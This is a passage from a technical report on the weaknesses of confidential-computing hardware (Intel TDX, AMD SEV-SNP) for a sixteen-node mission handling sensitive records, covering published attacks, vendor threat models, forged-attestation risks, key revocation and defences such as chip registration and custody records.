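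| StackWarp, January 2026 | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Control of the host's software | Malicious code running in a confidential virtual machine | Yes |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | AMD Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Control of the host's software | Access to protected memory and forged reports | Yes |
| Root seed extraction, May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | Software only | Reports for any firmware version | An update can't take back a stolen seed |
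| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 memory | Brief physical access and control of the host; $159 | On TDX, access to protected memory and forged reports; less on AMD | No |
| Mior, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Access to protected memory and forged reports | Firmware dated August; update for server makers planned for December |
| Skyfall, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | Data read from virtual machines | Microcode dated August; update for server makers planned for November |

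The stated costs cover equipment, not the researchers' time. DDRop's $159 is the price per device in a batch of ten, without assembly.

An update removes a software flaw only from machines that install it, so after an advisory the client has to raise the minimum versions in its verifier. Raising them doesn't work on EPYC Milan, because an attacker may have the root seed. The client should therefore leave that generation out of the mission.

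Updates can also take months to reach machines. AMD's firmware for Mior is dated 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the platform update only in December. Until then, a client who insisted on the complete fix might find no AMD machine to rent. A partial workaround for StackWarp is to turn off hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two streams of instructions. Zhang, one of StackWarp's discoverers, advises operators in idw's *StackWarp* (2026) to consider this for virtual machines that need high integrity.

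AMD is more prominent in the table, but Intel's firmware has had vulnerabilities too. Google's review of TDX 1.5 cites an earlier review by Microsoft and Intel that found several in the TDX Module.

### Physical attacks and the manufacturers' threat models

Most of the attacks in the table that need physical access have no fix. The manufacturers don't dispute the results, but they say such attacks fall outside their published threat models, which list the attacks their products are designed to resist.

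Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change Intel's earlier position that physical attacks on the memory bus are out of scope. AMD's notice on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the company plans no mitigation for the same reason. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

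AMD hasn't always applied this rule. It fixed BadRAM, perhaps because some versions of that attack need no physical access. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists administrator access to a machine with a non-compliant memory module as one alternative to physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers an attack on the security processor that needs physical access. AMD called the attack out of scope but issued updates for several EPYC generations.

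The manufacturers have a practical reason for their position. De Meulemeester and colleagues explain that today's server TEEs encrypt memory but don't check that the data in it is the latest version, a limitation that comes from supporting large cloud workloads. SC Media reports that a simple software patch can't solve this, so a fix probably has to wait for new processors.

Confidential computing is sold as protection from the cloud provider, but the provider has physical access to the machines. DDRop requires one brief visit to install a device, after which the attacker works entirely in software. Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. That might stop a visiting technician, but the provider already controls the host's kernel.

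Which side is right depends on whom the client fears. The manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks matters little if the threat is another tenant or an intruder with stolen administrator credentials, because neither can open the server, but it removes much of the protection the client is paying for if the operator is dishonest. The client with sixteen nodes chose confidential computing because it distrusts the operator, so it should include physical attacks in its own threat model even though the manufacturers don't.

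The threat-model exclusions also cover attacks that don't require physical access. TDXRay, a tool that runs on the host, traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses. In a document also titled *TDXRay*, AMD places all the demonstrated techniques outside the SEV-SNP threat model and recommends that developers write programs whose timing doesn't depend on secret data. The client could follow that advice for its own encryption code, but hardly for an entire language model server.

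### A false node in the mission

Suppose the operator has extracted the attestation key from one processor. The operator generates a key pair, sk and pk, on an ordinary server and signs a report for it with the extracted key. The report contains the approved launch measurement, current firmware versions, a debug flag set to "off" and the correct hash of pk and the nonce. The report passes all seven steps of the verifier's procedure. The client's key server then encrypts the data key with pk, and the operator decrypts it with sk.

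*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how the WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain project. The network then sent them its consensus seed, a secret meant for attested nodes.

The false node in the mission would also pass every refresh. The operator signs another report for each new nonce, so the 432 scheduled rounds and 72 unannounced ones all succeed. More frequent checks wouldn't help. The exposure formula applies only if the next round of evidence reveals the attack, and here no round does, so the exposure could last the full 72 hours.

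Runtime evidence fails too, because the operator can write any values into the forged report's registers and supply a matching log. The operator can also collect reports from genuine GPUs elsewhere and include their hashes in the forged report. The safeguard against borrowed GPU reports depends on measured code inside the virtual machine, and that code isn't running.

One false node can expose data held by the others. Genuine workers will send their prompts, including extracts from the records, to a false node that poses as a model server. One that poses as the orchestrator can direct all fifteen other nodes. Separate batch keys slow the exposure but don't stop it, because the false node qualifies for each new key.

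The number of false nodes that one stolen key supports depends on what the verifier counts:

| What the verifier requires | False nodes per stolen key |
|---|---|
| A valid report from any genuine chip | Any number |
| A different chip identifier for each node | One |
| Chip identifiers from a list signed before the mission | One, and only if that chip is on the list |

The verifier should take the hardware identifier from the manufacturer's certificate, because anyone who has the attestation key can write a different identifier in the attestation report. On AMD, it should also require VCEK signatures, because a VLEK isn't tied to one chip and someone who stole one could use it to impersonate any number of machines.

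Counting distinct chips doesn't catch attacks such as DDRop, in which a genuine chip signs a false measurement. Each machine has its own valid certificate, so the verifier finds the expected sixteen different chips. But the attacker has to compromise every machine they want to misrepresent.

### Revoking stolen keys

After TEE.fail, Intel updated its revocation lists, so a verifier with the current list should reject reports from the researchers' bot. The researchers' sample verification tool would still accept them, because it came with a copy of the old list. The client's verifier should therefore fetch new lists throughout the mission, not just at the start. On AMD, it also has to keep its own list of blocked chips up to date.

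Revocation works only after somebody reports the leak. Researchers publish their findings, but an operator that stole a key to read its customers' records would not report the theft.

It is also unclear how a machine could return to service after its key has leaked. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's forum, Elod asks whether the owner could provision new keys and add a physical audit and locks. New keys alone would help little if the owner could extract them the same way. For a three-day mission, the client should remove the machine permanently.

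### Registering the chips

WireTap recommends against letting arbitrary parties join a network as trusted nodes, according to the same Ethereum forum post. Without that restriction, a thief anywhere could use a stolen key to pose as a new machine. The mission's signed membership list already blocks this, because a key from an unlisted chip gets no access.

The list protects much less against the operator, which has access to every chip on it. WireTap took under 45 minutes per machine. At that rate, one person with one set of equipment could extract keys from sixteen machines within 12 hours, before the mission began. With DDRop, sixteen devices would cost about $2,500 in parts, if one per machine is enough. Registration forces the operator to attack each machine separately, but the time and money required are trivial if the records are valuable.

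If the client compiles the list of identifiers from a first round of attestation, as suggested earlier, the operator can include a chip whose key it has already extracted. If the client instead got the identifiers from the server's manufacturer, it would know which chips were delivered, but not what happened to them afterwards.

### Evidence of physical custody

A processor's report contains no evidence about who has opened the server. The client would need other evidence for that, such as tamper-evident seals, access logs, camera recordings and inspections by someone independent of the operator.

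This evidence has to cover more than the 72 hours. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways an attacker could reach a machine, including through data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery or installation, and access compelled by law enforcement or governments. A thief can also remove the device once the device has extracted a key, so an inspector might find a normal server. The records should go back to the server's delivery, and any unexplained gap should disqualify the machine.

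A client that can't get such records can still choose among operators. A large cloud provider with strict access controls and a reputation to protect is safer than an unknown company offering cheap GPUs. But the client then has to rely on the provider's conduct, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. For its most sensitive data, the client could keep the machines in a building it controls.

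### Using hardware from several manufacturers

The client could also divide the mission between Intel and AMD machines. This doesn't protect against attacks that affect both, such as TEE.fail and DDRop. For other attacks, the benefit depends on how the client uses the two kinds of machine.

Suppose each manufacturer's TEE has a 10% chance of being broken during the mission, independently of the other. If half the nodes use Intel and half use AMD, and both halves process confidential records, the chance that some records leak is:

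1 − 0.9² = 19%

With one manufacturer, the chance of a leak would be 10%. Mixing hardware has made a leak more likely, although a leak from one half would expose fewer records if the two halves share no data.

The calculation is different for false results. If an Intel node and an AMD node do the same work and the client accepts only matching answers, an attacker has to break both nodes, and the chance of that is 1%. This check doubles the work and suits deterministic calculations better than language models, which can give different answers to the same prompt.

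Using machines from a second manufacturer also lets the client move its work after an advisory. If researchers publish a new attack on AMD's firmware on the second day, the client can stop releasing keys to the AMD nodes and continue on the Intel nodes. It would need enough spare machines and reference values ready for both manufacturers. Any records that the AMD nodes had already decrypted would remain exposed.
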